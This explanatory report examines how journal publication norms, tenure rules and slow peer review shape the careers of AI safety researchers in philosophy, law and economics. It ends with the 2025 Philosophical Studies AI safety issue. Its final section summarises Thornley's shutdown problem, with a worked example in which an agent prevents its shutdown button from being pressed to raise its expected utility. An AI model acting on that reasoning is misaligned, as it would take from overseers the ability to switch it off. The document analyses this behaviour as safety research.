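# Journal publication requirements and the careers of AI safety researchers outside computer science

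## What counts as a publication in different academic fields

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it is technical work on machine-learning models, but philosophers, lawyers, economists and political scientists also contribute. They ask, for example, what goals an AI system ought to have, who should pay when one causes damage, and how states could verify an agreement to limit AI development. Many of these people work at universities or hope to, and universities decide whom to hire and keep partly on the basis of publications. Fields differ in which publications they value. In computer science, a conference paper can count as much as a journal article. In most other fields, journal articles count most, though in some, books are equally important.

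Much safety research first appears in none of these forms. Researchers post it as a preprint, a manuscript made public before or without peer review (assessment by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it), or write it up on a site such as the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, where readers comment but nobody formally reviews the work. The founders of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, say the classic problems of journals are slowness, expense and conservatism. If they are right, a safety researcher in a philosophy department or law school has to put work through a slow system to keep the job. How much the delay matters depends on which stages are slow and what the researcher loses while waiting.

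### From manuscript to journal issue

Suppose an assistant professor of philosophy writes a paper on when an AI system would have reason to resist shutdown. She posts it on PhilArchive, a free archive of philosophy manuscripts, and anyone can read it within days. A legal scholar would more likely use the archive SSRN. An economist might release a similar manuscript as a working paper, often in an institute's series. "Working paper" is the term for a preprint in economics and related fields.

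She then submits the paper to a journal. Philosophy journals expect to be the only one considering a manuscript, so if one rejects it, she has to start again at another. An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. If he thinks it is promising, he looks for reviewers, usually two or three academics who work unpaid. After reading their reports, he rejects the paper, accepts it, or asks her to revise and resubmit it, in which case he has the new version reviewed again. Leading philosophy journals reject most submissions, so a good paper may go through several journals before one accepts it.

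After a journal accepts an article, the publisher still has to copy-edit it, send page proofs, put it online and, often much later, assign it to an issue with a volume and page numbers. The wait after final acceptance may exceed a year, according to Arizona State University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines for Philosophy* (2025). This wait is mostly harmless to the author's career. The Arizona State guidelines count an article as a publication once it is "forthcoming", meaning accepted and in need of no further revision by the author, and they allow a letter from the journal as evidence if there are no page proofs yet. The University of Florida's *Department of Economics Tenure and Promotion Clarifications* (2025) also gives acceptance and publication equal value.

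### Who reads the list

A hiring committee is the first to read a candidate's publications. Under UNC School of Law's *Faculty Hiring, Promotion, Reappointment, & Tenure Procedures*, the dean appoints a committee each year to screen candidates and invite the promising ones to campus. The full faculty then votes on whether to recommend an offer, and many of those voters will not know the candidate's subject.

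The second reading decides tenure, a permanent post that follows a probation of several years. Under Saint Louis University's *Rank and Tenure Procedures and Criteria* (2026) for philosophy, probation lasts at most six years, but a candidate who started in the autumn must apply by 1 September of the sixth academic year and submit the material for outside evaluators by the preceding 1 May. This leaves about four years and eight months to produce it. The head of department asks six outside scholars for letters and needs at least four. The tenured philosophers read the file, discuss it and vote by secret ballot. The file then goes in turn to a college committee, the dean, a university-wide committee and the provost, the university's chief academic officer.

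At each step the readers know less about the subject. A provost who trained as a chemist cannot tell whether an argument about shutdown and rational choice is new, and neither can most members of a university-wide committee. They can rely on the outside letters and on where the paper appeared. Acceptance by a selective journal shows that specialists have already judged the paper favourably, and it takes up only one line of a CV. Departments write this reliance on venue into their rules. Arizona State's philosophers weigh the "stature and selectiveness" of the venue. Lafayette College's *Scholarship Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion* (2026), which cover economics, list published journal rankings and citation scores such as the Journal Impact Factor among the indicators of a journal's quality. American University's *Criteria for Tenure and Promotion of Tenure-Line Faculty* (2022), which its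 economists drew up, calls such measures imperfect but still uses them.

Departments consider more than the venue. Saint Louis's philosophers would decline to recommend a candidate with six or more articles if they judged the articles too weak, and Florida's economists say strong letters are especially important because publication and citation lag so far behind the work. An outside evaluator who knows the AI safety literature can therefore tell a committee that a preprint changed the debate, but has to persuade people who see no journal listed for it.

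The third audience is funders, whose reviewers typically read the publication list next to the proposal as evidence that the applicant finishes projects. Some governments also tie money or promotion to articles in journals on an official list. Grants can in turn count toward tenure, so a well-placed early article can help a tenure case both directly and by helping to win a grant. Saint Louis University gives its philosophers a little credit for applying for a grant and more for winning one, while Arizona State's philosophers count a grant in a candidate's favour but don't penalise candidates without one.

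### What each field counts

American departments usually treat the main kinds of work as follows.

| | Computer science | Philosophy | Law | Economics | Political science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Journal article** | Full credit | Main form of credit | Main form of credit, usually in a law review | Main form of credit | Main form of credit, with books |
| **Conference paper** | Full credit if reviewed | Usually a talk; minor credit | Credit if it becomes a published article | Sign of promise | Minor credit |
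| **Book** | Credit, but not expected | Can replace articles; unusual before tenure | Can replace articles | Less than articles | Can replace articles |
| **Preprint** | Minor credit; citations help | Sign of work in progress | Some schools assess unpublished drafts | Sign of promise | Minor credit |
| **Forum post** | Minor credit at best | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

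Departments write their own rules, and exceptions to the norms of a field are easy to find. The philosophy department at Hamilton College, for instance, lists peer-reviewed conference papers with books and journal articles among the most significant evidence of scholarship.

The number of articles candidates need also varies, though nearly every department denies having a fixed number. Arizona State advises philosophers to aim for at least six publications. Saint Louis University expects philosophers to have five to seven reviewed articles or a monograph of at least five chapters. For political scientists, its *Rank and Tenure Procedures and Criteria* (2025) puts the usual figure at four or five articles or an equivalent book. Florida's economists give five to six articles in leading journals as an example of a sufficient record. Law schools ask for fewer, longer pieces. UNC asks for the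 equivalent of three articles, and Lewis & Clark Law School's *Promotion and Tenure Reviews* asks for the equivalent of two. One paper stuck in review is about a sixth of the target for Arizona State's philosophers and half of the minimum at Lewis & Clark, where students rather than professors edit most of the journals a candidate would use.

The gap between fields is clearest with preprints, because two departments of one university can treat them differently. Under American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) for computer science, an arXiv preprint is a non-refereed publication, and the candidate may use its citations as evidence of impact. American University's economists do not count a working paper as scholarship, and consider its quality only to judge whether more articles are likely to follow. Saint Louis's political scientists say that working papers and papers in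 conference proceedings would not normally earn tenure on their own. UNC's law professors are the most permissive of these groups. They send outside reviewers any piece that is published, submitted or substantially ready for submission, so a manuscript can enter the tenure review before any journal has accepted it.

Policy reports also matter because think tanks and governments publish much of the research on how to regulate AI. Boston University's *Department of Political Science Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* (2023) states that work for governments or non-governmental organisations is generally not equivalent to peer-reviewed publication, but can serve as a measure of productivity and impact if it is based on relevant research. Lewis & Clark allows institutional white papers, legal briefs and testimony to legislatures to supplement a candidate's articles, but not to replace any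 of them.

Rules on forum posts are rare. Creighton University's *Journalism, Media and Computing Rank and Tenure Standards* (2016) say that popular blogs can count in computer science if they have an impact on the academic or professional community, but with less weight than reviewed work. A philosopher at Saint Louis might list a widely read post under "non-academic publications", which the department weighs by their impact, and a political scientist there might argue that an unrefereed piece had received considerable attention, but neither route looks dependable. The Alignment journal's founders say that universities regard reviewing on forums as informal, so the experts who do it generally get no reward for their time.

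### The computer science exception

Computer scientists treat reviewed conference papers as equal to journal articles because their field moves quickly and a conference gives a fast, dated decision. FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, took papers for its 2026 meeting until 13 January and set 8 April for the final decisions, twelve weeks later. It also lets authors from other fields present a paper without publishing it in full, so that a journal can still take it. A talk at a philosophy conference often rests on a draft, whereas a computing conference has reviewers judge the complete paper and publishes it in its proceedings as the permanent version. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, a statement for the Computing Research Association, give acceptance rates below 20% as typical of very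 competitive conferences and rank conference publication "on par with or preferred to journals". In 1999 David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman objected to judging computer scientists by journal articles alone in the association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quoted them in proposing separate criteria for its computer science department. According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends the association's current statement to the college's tenure committee with each file, to help its members understand what a conference paper is worth.

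### Three kinds of delay

People who complain that journals are slow may mean that others have to wait to read the work, that reviewers take a long time to certify it, or that the author has to wait for career credit. These delays can differ by years for the same paper.

Under the Saint Louis calendar, the imagined philosopher might post her preprint in September of her third academic year. One journal takes four months to reject the paper, a second takes seven to ask for revisions, and five more pass before it accepts. Other researchers can read the paper as soon as she posts it, but certification comes sixteen months later, in January of her fourth year. Her department votes on tenure in September of her sixth year, three years after the preprint went up. The preprint lets others read her work sooner, but it doesn't speed up certification or the tenure vote.

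Certification by peer review is useful for more than getting jobs. The Alignment journal's founders note that people who explain AI risks to the public prefer to rely on peer-reviewed research, so workshop papers are seldom useful to them. Outsiders who cannot check an argument themselves depend on peer review much as the provost does.

The third delay is different because universities award credit on fixed dates. Having a paper accepted six months sooner would not ordinarily bring the philosopher's tenure decision forward. A slow journal hurts her when it pushes an acceptance past a deadline, and the first serious deadline comes early. Saint Louis reviews its philosophers in their third year and, because journals are slow, expects perhaps one or two accepted papers by then. A candidate with no acceptances has to show a substantial number of finished works on their way into review. If she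 cannot, the department will warn her that tenure is unlikely and may make the fourth year her last. A doctoral student on the job market faces a similar deadline every hiring season.

Some departments give some credit for papers before a journal accepts them. Florida's economics department estimates that the leading journals in its field take more than two years on average from first submission to publication. It looks favourably on a pending invitation to revise and resubmit, and considers eventual publication very likely if the invitation is from a top journal. Arizona State's philosophy department counts papers under review only as evidence that the candidate is still producing research.

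## The philosophy job market and its journals

Most philosophers first face a publication deadline on the job market, where a slow journal decision can set a candidate back a whole hiring season. How serious this is depends on how many publications departments expect and how long each one takes to get.

### Publications at the point of hire

The fullest recent figures come from *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market*, an April 2026 guest post on a philosophy news site by Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University. LaCroix co-directs Academic Philosophy Data Analysis (APDA), which surveys philosophy students and graduates about their training and careers. In its 2025 survey, APDA asked current doctoral students how many publications they had and graduates how many they had at graduation. Graduates with a permanent academic post also reported how many they had when they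 were hired for it.

| Stage | Mean publications | Median | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current student | 1.26 | 0 | 165 |
| Graduation | 2.01 | 1 | 296 |
| First permanent post | 5.45 | 4 | 255 |

LaCroix calls these publications articles, but the survey question covered "peer-reviewed or invited publications", including book chapters and work accepted but not yet published. A new hire with four "articles" might therefore have two journal articles and two invited chapters. The medians are a better guide than the means, because a few respondents reported very long lists (one gave 50 publications at first permanent post, the maximum on the survey's slider). Books are rare at this stage, and the median new hire has none, though LaCroix sees some evidence that candidates with a book need fewer articles.

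LaCroix found no significant rise or fall in the number of publications at graduation between the cohorts of 2014 and 2025, although philosophers often say that departments demand more than they used to. The level is less certain than the trend, because LaCroix's post puts the cohort averages between roughly two and four, which is hard to reconcile with its overall average of 2.01. The number of publications at first permanent job appears to fall, but LaCroix attributes this largely to timing. Someone who graduated in 2024 and already has a permanent job must have found it quickly, without spending years publishing in temporary jobs.

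The market may have become harder even though the publication count is flat. APDA did not ask where the work appeared, so its data would not show a shift toward more selective journals. If journals now accept a smaller share of papers than in 2014, a candidate also needs more submissions to get the same two publications.

The number of publications a graduate has predicts, to some extent, who gets a permanent academic post. Graduates who went on to permanent academic posts had a mean of 2.62 publications at graduation (median two), compared with 1.48 (median one) for those in temporary academic posts and 0.78 (median zero) for those who left academia. Hiring committees probably don't explain all of this gap, since a student who plans to leave academia has little reason to spend a year revising a paper for a journal. LaCroix concludes that the number at graduation is a better predictor of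 how quickly people find a permanent post than of whether they find one.

The average number of publications at graduation ranges from fewer than one in some doctoral programmes to seven in others, and the programmes with the best placement records typically average between one and three. LaCroix suggests that students at prestigious departments can rely on the department's reputation and contacts, while students elsewhere publish more to make up for lacking these. If so, a slow journal most harms candidates from less prestigious departments, because they have no other way to show a committee that they are good.

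Philosophers who hire described something similar in reply to the post. One professor at a research university wrote that the department wants a publication or two as proof that the candidate can publish, and then judges the quality of the ideas. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who has served on hiring committees, had happily hired people with no publications and an unfinished doctorate, but regarded having no publications after two or three years of postdoctoral work as a serious warning. These are only two accounts, but they fit the survey. Candidates who do not find a permanent post at once tend to roughly double their publications before they do, so the median of four includes both people hired early with few publications and people who spent years adding more. Doctoral students therefore don't need four by graduation. They most need the first one or two acceptances, and the expected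 number grows with each year in temporary posts.

### The queue at the leading journals

It can be hard to get a paper into a leading philosophy journal. The Journal of Philosophy, one of the most prestigious, received 403 submissions between 1 January and 1 July 2025, according to the statistics reproduced in Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025). By 1 July the editors had accepted one. They had desk-rejected 192 after an average of 17 days, rejected 63 with comments after an average of 77 days, and invited revised versions of nine after an average of 90 days. Another 30 had failed a preliminary check or been withdrawn, and 108 still awaited a decision.

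The single acceptance drew a lot of attention, and Daily Nous later added a correction. The figures cover only papers submitted in 2025, so they leave out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025. One commenter extrapolated from the previous year and estimated that the real number of acceptances in those six months was closer to 20. Another commenter, Douglas Portmore, explained why the original number could not measure selectivity. A journal that never accepts a paper in less than eight months will have accepted none of a year's submissions six months into that year, whether it eventually accepts 2% of them or 50%.

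The same statistics allow a rough estimate of the final acceptance rate. Weatherson noted in the discussion that the journal had accepted about 90% of revised papers the year before. At that rate, the nine invitations to revise and one acceptance should lead to about nine published papers, or 3% of the 295 submissions no longer in progress. This is probably too low, because many of the 108 undecided papers had already survived the quick desk rejection. If all of them had, and they were then accepted at the same rate as the 73 papers that received a later decision, the journal would accept about 13 more, for a total of 22 out of 403, or 5.5%. The true rate should be between these two figures. Alyssa Timin, replying for the journal, agreed that papers submitted in 2025 had a slightly lower chance of acceptance than those submitted the year before.

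Ethics, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, is harder still to publish in. By April 2024, it had accepted ten of the 510 papers submitted in 2022, or 2%. Only one paper was still undecided, so these figures do not have the flaw that Portmore described.

Philosophers disagree about whether so much rejection serves any purpose. A junior academic in the same discussion argued that journals create the scarcity themselves and add to their own work. Many rejected papers are good enough for another excellent journal, and each new submission needs new referees, which slows every decision. Kenny Easwaran replied that readers' time is limited too. If readers can manage 100 papers a year from a journal, they can still manage only 100 when submissions rise from 1,000 to 5,000. Jamie Dreier, a founding editor of an online open-access journal, added that online journals still have to pay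 for typesetting and a manager's salary.

Easwaran's point explains why a single journal would stay small, but it is a less convincing defence of the whole system. A paper that three journals reject and a fourth publishes still takes up readers' attention. The rejections moved it to a less prestigious journal and took up three rounds of editors' and sometimes referees' time. This sorting is useful to hiring committees. It is one of six functions of journals that Habgood-Coote (2024) distinguishes in *What are philosophy journals for?*, which discusses what some philosophers call a "publication emergency". Journals communicate work, direct attention to it, distribute credit, filter out bad papers, edit the rest and keep a record. A job candidate is waiting mainly for the credit and the filtering.

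### How long an acceptance takes

Philosophy journals require exclusive submission, so the waits for successive decisions add up. Let *p* be the chance that a journal accepts the paper and *t* the average number of months per decision. The author always makes one submission, and with probability 1 − *p* has to start again. The expected number of submissions *N* therefore satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p* and an expected wait of *t*/*p* months. American law reviews allow simultaneous submissions, so the waits overlap.

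*Philosophical Studies* is a natural example for the formula because it published a special issue on AI safety in 2025. The APA Journal Survey, a website where authors record what happened to their submissions, listed 743 initial verdicts for the journal, with an acceptance rate of 20.46%, an average response time of 4.2 months and an average publication time of 8.5 months. At those values, an author needs 4.9 submissions on average and waits 4.2/0.2046, or about 20.5 months, for an acceptance. Publication takes another 8.5 months, for a total of 29 months.

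This result depends on what the three figures mean, and only the acceptance rate is easy to reconstruct: the 46 papers accepted at once plus the 106 accepted after revision, divided by 743. (Authors reported 131 verdicts on revised papers but only 118 invitations to revise or conditional acceptances, so the records are slightly inconsistent.) The website doesn't define response time or publication time. Response time may or may not include the second round of review after a revision, and publication time could run from acceptance or from the original submission. In one entry, the author gave nine months for the response and 17 for publication, which fits either reading. If publication time runs from submission, it already includes the last review, and the total drops from 29 months to about 25. The difference matters little for a job application, because departments count accepted papers.

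Self-selection among the people who report is a much bigger problem. The APA Journal Survey's page for the *Journal of Philosophy* lists an acceptance rate of 21.55%, about four to seven times the rate that the journal's own statistics suggest. Authors reported that 13% of their submissions were accepted at the first verdict, whereas the journal had accepted only one paper out of 403 at that stage, and several philosophers discussing those statistics were surprised that there was even one. Authors whose papers are accepted are evidently far more likely to fill in the form, and those who wait a long time may be too. The survey's average response time is 7.7 months, while the journal's own averages ranged from 17 to 90 days, though those averages leave out slow papers that were still undecided.

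If reports about Philosophical Studies are inflated by the same factor, its true acceptance rate would be around 3 to 5%. They may not be, since different authors report on different journals, but 5% is a reasonable second value to try. At 4.2 months per decision, the expected wait becomes 84 months, or seven years, and 92.5 months with publication added.

Seven years is almost certainly too long, because a journal that rejects 95% of papers usually rejects most of them fast. The Journal of Philosophy's editors took an average of 34 days, or 1.1 months, to decide on 265 papers. At that average and a 5% acceptance rate, the expected wait falls back to 22 months. But that average is too low because it omits the 108 papers still undecided. If each of those took six months, the average would rise to 76 days and the expected wait to 50 months.

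| Acceptance rate | Months per decision | Average submissions | Average months to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.46% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 20.5 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 20 | 22 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 20 | 84 |

Authors resent desk rejection, but almost nothing does more to keep waiting times tolerable. The danger for an author is rejection after a year with referees. In reports on Philosophical Studies dated between August 2024 and May 2026, response times range from about three days to 18.6 months, and several rejections took more than a year.

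The formula also assumes that every journal is equally likely to accept the paper and that the author never gives up. Authors usually start with a famous journal and work down to less selective ones, so their chances improve as they go, and referees' comments may improve the paper. Few would submit the same manuscript twenty times. But the formula also leaves out time spent revising between submissions. A philosopher who commented on the Journal of Philosophy's statistics under the name Matt recalled losing papers for over a year at key times on the job market while trying to get into a "big" journal.

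For a doctoral student, the average wait matters less than the chance of an acceptance before applications are due. Suppose a student finishes a paper on whether an AI system would resist shutdown two years before going on the market. At 4.2 months per decision, the student can get five decisions in that time. The chance that at least one is an acceptance is 68% if the acceptance rate is 20.46%, and 23% if it is 5%. Exclusive submission applies to each manuscript separately, so a student with two equally good papers in circulation has a 90% chance of at least one acceptance at the higher rate and a 40% chance at the lower. This favours people who can write several papers early over people who spend the same years on one ambitious project.

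### More submissions in 2026

The queue has probably grown since these figures were collected. In *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, a manuscript system many publishers use, reported that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth the year before had been 17%. Editors were already rejecting more papers without review. They issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025.

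These numbers cover all fields, and growth varied greatly with the size of the journal. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. A journal like the Journal of Philosophy, with about 200 a quarter, falls between the two, so neither figure is a good guide to its growth. There is also evidence of the same pressure within philosophy, though it doesn't include a count. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, writes that philosophy journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

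If a journal has a fixed number of places and submissions rise by a third, the acceptance rate falls by a quarter. In the Philosophical Studies example, it would drop from 20.46% to 15.4%, and the expected wait would grow from 20.5 months to 27, even if editors decided as quickly as before. This assumes the additional papers are as good as the old ones. If most of them are poor papers that an editor can reject in ten minutes, a serious author's chance of acceptance barely changes, but decisions slow down because editors have more to read and referees are no easier to find. Dahl could not tell from the submission data how much of the growth was poor AI-assisted work and how much was ordinary research. Growth in ordinary research would be worse for philosophers on the job market, because good competing papers take up places as well as time.

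### AI companies as employers

A philosopher who works on AI safety might now avoid the queue by taking a job at an AI company. Newspapers and magazines published many articles about such jobs in 2026. According to the University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), which summarises a piece in The Economist, AI companies sometimes make philosophers an offer before they graduate. Going by the medians in LaCroix's survey, a doctoral student at that stage would typically have one publication or none. If such offers were common, journals would matter much less to these philosophers' careers.

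The best public count of philosophers at AI firms is Daily Nous' list *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), first posted in March and updated in July. It named five at Anthropic: Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein, Jackson Kernion and Harvey Lederman. It also named five at Google DeepMind: Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas. In the comments, David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, added Heather Whitney, a research counsel at Anthropic who had completed all of a philosophy doctorate except the dissertation. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* places Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind.

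That makes six at each company, which matches the New York Times's count of at least half a dozen each, which Meyer repeats in *First the revenge of the trades, now the humanities are laughing*. The real totals are probably higher. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers. The Week also mentions a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "hundreds of moral philosophers" worked on ChatGPT's rules, but a number that large sounds more like consultation than permanent staff. Some philosophers do this sort of work on the side. Samuel Elgin, who commented on the list of names, is paid to give AI systems moral dilemmas and write up how well they reason.

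Even if the two companies employ several times as many philosophers as anyone has named, the number is small next to the academic market. APDA's survey alone reached at least 371 people with permanent academic posts, and it did not reach everyone. Brian Leiter, a philosopher and legal scholar who runs a widely read blog about the profession, made this point in Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*. He was responding to Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, who told The Economist that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" staff. Leiter called this obvious nonsense, since only a handful have left for AI companies and there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them. He asked for figures. Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked for Google and Meta, also disputes the media's picture of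 a new career path for philosophers. His *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* finds the situation more complicated and less clear.

The press coverage is also unclear about who these philosophers are. Max DuBoff, commenting on Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026), a post about the New York Times article, complained that the newspaper began with undergraduate philosophy majors but then discussed only people with doctoral training. Another commenter joked that the newspaper had asked a few PhDs from New York University and Oxford whether they were underemployed. Candidates from such universities also tend to do well on the academic market with few publications, so their success at AI companies is weak evidence of how a graduate of a less famous department would fare.

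Several of the philosophers hired had strong academic records. Levinstein was a tenured associate professor at the University of Illinois (Leiter Reports, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, 2026), and Lederman was on leave from the University of Texas. Lisa Miracchi Titus held tenure before moving to Meta. Universities had already judged the publications of at least Levinstein and Titus good enough for a permanent post. This does not prove that the companies cared about journals. They may have wanted people whose work they already knew, and in philosophy such people usually have journal articles because they would not otherwise have kept their jobs.

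Carlsmith reached Anthropic by another route, which he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, where he came to lead a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Researchers there published their work in long public reports. Anthropic hired him to help design the character of its Claude models. His case shows that a philosopher can reach an AI company without first holding a university post, but he had spent almost seven years doing full-time research at an organisation that did not need journal articles from him. A doctoral student can hardly count on finding such a position.

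Companies may also require skills that philosophy departments do not. A commenter named Brandon, who was close to finishing a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, wrote under the list of names that most positions at AI companies required hands-on programming experience, which his training had not included. Someone like him may find it easier to publish a journal article than to get that experience. Some critics, according to The Week, also suspect the companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. If they are right, these jobs could disappear when the publicity is no longer worth the salaries.

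Universities have also been advertising for the same expertise. In *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), Charles Lassiter used an AI model to search the advertisements on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy posts in the English-speaking world. The share that mentioned AI or a related term rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Lassiter checked samples by hand and estimates that the figure for any one year could be off by 10 to 15%, which is far too little to affect the trend. More than half of the posts have been junior since 2015, and tenure-track posts have outnumbered fixed-term posts in every complete year since 2016. A philosopher of AI thus has a better chance of a university career than a decade ago, and that career still depends mostly on publishing in journals.

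The shortage of specialists might lead universities themselves to loosen the publication requirement. In Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), Leiter cited Lassiter's analysis, put philosophy of AI's share of advertisements at more than 20%, and predicted "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers know the subject well. Chalmers has also said that demand for philosophers with AI training exceeds supply. A department filling such a post may settle for a candidate with one accepted paper and a good preprint. That person would still face a tenure review some six years later, and unless the department changes its rules, the committee will expect the usual number of articles.

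## The AI safety issue of Philosophical Studies, from draft to print

Philosophical Studies, whose waiting times were the example above, published a special issue on AI safety in 2025. A special issue collects papers on one topic, and guest editors who know the topic usually choose them. This one grew out of a fellowship for philosophers. Several of the fellows posted dated drafts online before the journal accepted their papers, so readers can measure how long each stage took and see how much an argument changed before publication.

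### The fellowship

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, ran the fellowship. According to the center's *About Us*, the field's concepts are still imprecise, and philosophers are well suited to clarifying them. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers $60,000, plus student fees and a housing allowance, to work on such problems from January to August 2023. A $1,433,000 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship, a workshop and prizes in safety competitions. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the grant to February 2023.

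At least eleven philosophers took part. Visiting speakers included the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Lara Buchak and the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports that the fellows wrote eighteen papers, on topics such as whether AI systems would accept correction and what might happen if several powerful systems competed. They posted some drafts on a forum for comment, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

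In June 2023, while the fellowship was still running, the Center advertised the special issue, with a 1 November deadline for papers. The guest editors were Hendrycks and one of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini.

Some fellows had work in other journals before then. By early October the Center had announced four articles, two of them in AI & Society and one in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science. The first announcement came on 30 June, less than six months after the fellowship began. The authors may have started some of this work before the fellowship, so the timing doesn't prove that the journals were fast. Still, those who applied for jobs that autumn already had an article to list.

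The special issue is number 7 of volume 182. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 items in it, which take up 584 pages. Eight have a fellow as first author. The other fourteen first authors include Iason Gabriel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Adam Bales and Benjamin Levinstein, who are all on the list of philosophers at AI companies discussed above. The editors also accepted papers that attack standard arguments for AI risk, such as David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis".

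### Dates for six papers

The dates are most complete for three of the fellows. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that giving an AI system moral rules need not make it safe. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why it is hard to build a useful AI system that lets people switch it off. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow (2023) questions a well-known argument that an AI system with almost any goal would seek resources and try to survive.

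Three other papers have partial dates. Goldstein and Robinson wrote about AI systems that seek their own shutdown, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote about alternatives to human preferences as a target for alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), the opening article, discusses which research belongs to the field. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Paper | First public draft | Acceptance | Online | Pages in the 2025 issue |
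|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Alessandro | 27 May 2023 | 25 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 1681–1704 |
| Goldstein and Robinson | 31 May 2023 | by 19 June 2024 | by 2025 | 1567–1579 |
| Gallow | 14 June 2023 | by 6 April 2024 | 6 April 2024 | 1581–1607 |
| Thornley | 24 October 2023 | 8 April 2024 | 19 June 2024 | 1653–1680 |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | by 2024 | by 2025 | by 2025 | 1813–1863 |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | by June 2025 | by 24 June 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 1495–1518 |

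Drafts of the four papers with dated drafts were free online from the first date in each row, so readers did not have to wait for the journal. Readers on the forum could also criticise the drafts at once.

The delay in certification, measured from draft to acceptance, was 167 days for Thornley and 364 for D'Alessandro. Most of the difference arose before the submission deadline, because D'Alessandro posted a draft five months ahead of it and Thornley eight days ahead. Acceptance came 159 days after the deadline for Thornley and 206 days after it for D'Alessandro. Gallow's article was already online 157 days after the deadline. If the authors submitted early, the journal took longer than these figures show.

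Authors who reported to the APA Journal Survey waited an average of 4.2 months for a response from Philosophical Studies. The special issue was therefore no faster at reaching a decision, although its five to seven months include any time for revision, which the survey's figure may leave out. Avoiding rejection would have saved much more time. Failed submissions make up most of the earlier estimate of 20.5 months to an acceptance, and guest editors who had asked for papers on AI safety were unlikely to reject one because the topic seemed odd. The 22 items they published don't show how many papers they rejected for other reasons.

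How much career credit a researcher got for a paper depended on when they applied for jobs. The fellowship ended in August 2023, and a fellow who applied that autumn could list a paper for the special issue only as a draft or under review. By autumn 2024, D'Alessandro, Gallow and Thornley could all list an accepted article.

The wait for the printed issue was longer than the wait for acceptance. The issue can't have been complete before 24 June 2025, when its opening article, *What is AI safety?* (2025), went online, at least a year after the other three articles. Under the tenure rules described earlier, this wait is harmless. The opening article may have been late because one of the guest editors co-wrote it. Its preprint cites an American government document dated 21 May 2024, so the two authors were still working on it more than six months after the deadline for everyone else.

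### Thornley and the shutdown button

Thornley considers an agent, an AI system that acts in pursuit of goals. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, leave the button alone, and otherwise do its job well. In the first theorem, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects someone to press it with probability *g*. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises the probability to *h*. The choice affects nothing else.

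For an agent that maximises expected utility, the result takes one line of algebra. Let *U* be the value the agent assigns to staying on and *P* the value it assigns to shutting down. An action that leads to shutdown with probability *q* is worth *qP* + (1 − *q*)*U*, which equals *U* − *q*(*U* − *P*). If *U* is greater than *P*, the agent does best with the smallest *q*, so it tries to protect itself from the shutdown button. If *P* is greater, it tries to get someone to press the button. It has no reason to interfere only if *U* and *P* are equal. Suppose *U* is 10, *P* is 4, and the agent can lower the probability of shutdown from 50% to 10%. Interfering would raise its expected utility from 7 to 9.4, so it would interfere unless the effort itself lowered its utility by more than 2.4.

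Thornley's theorem applies to a wider class of agents because it does not assume that they maximise expected utility. It uses weaker conditions instead, one of which is that an agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on its other options.

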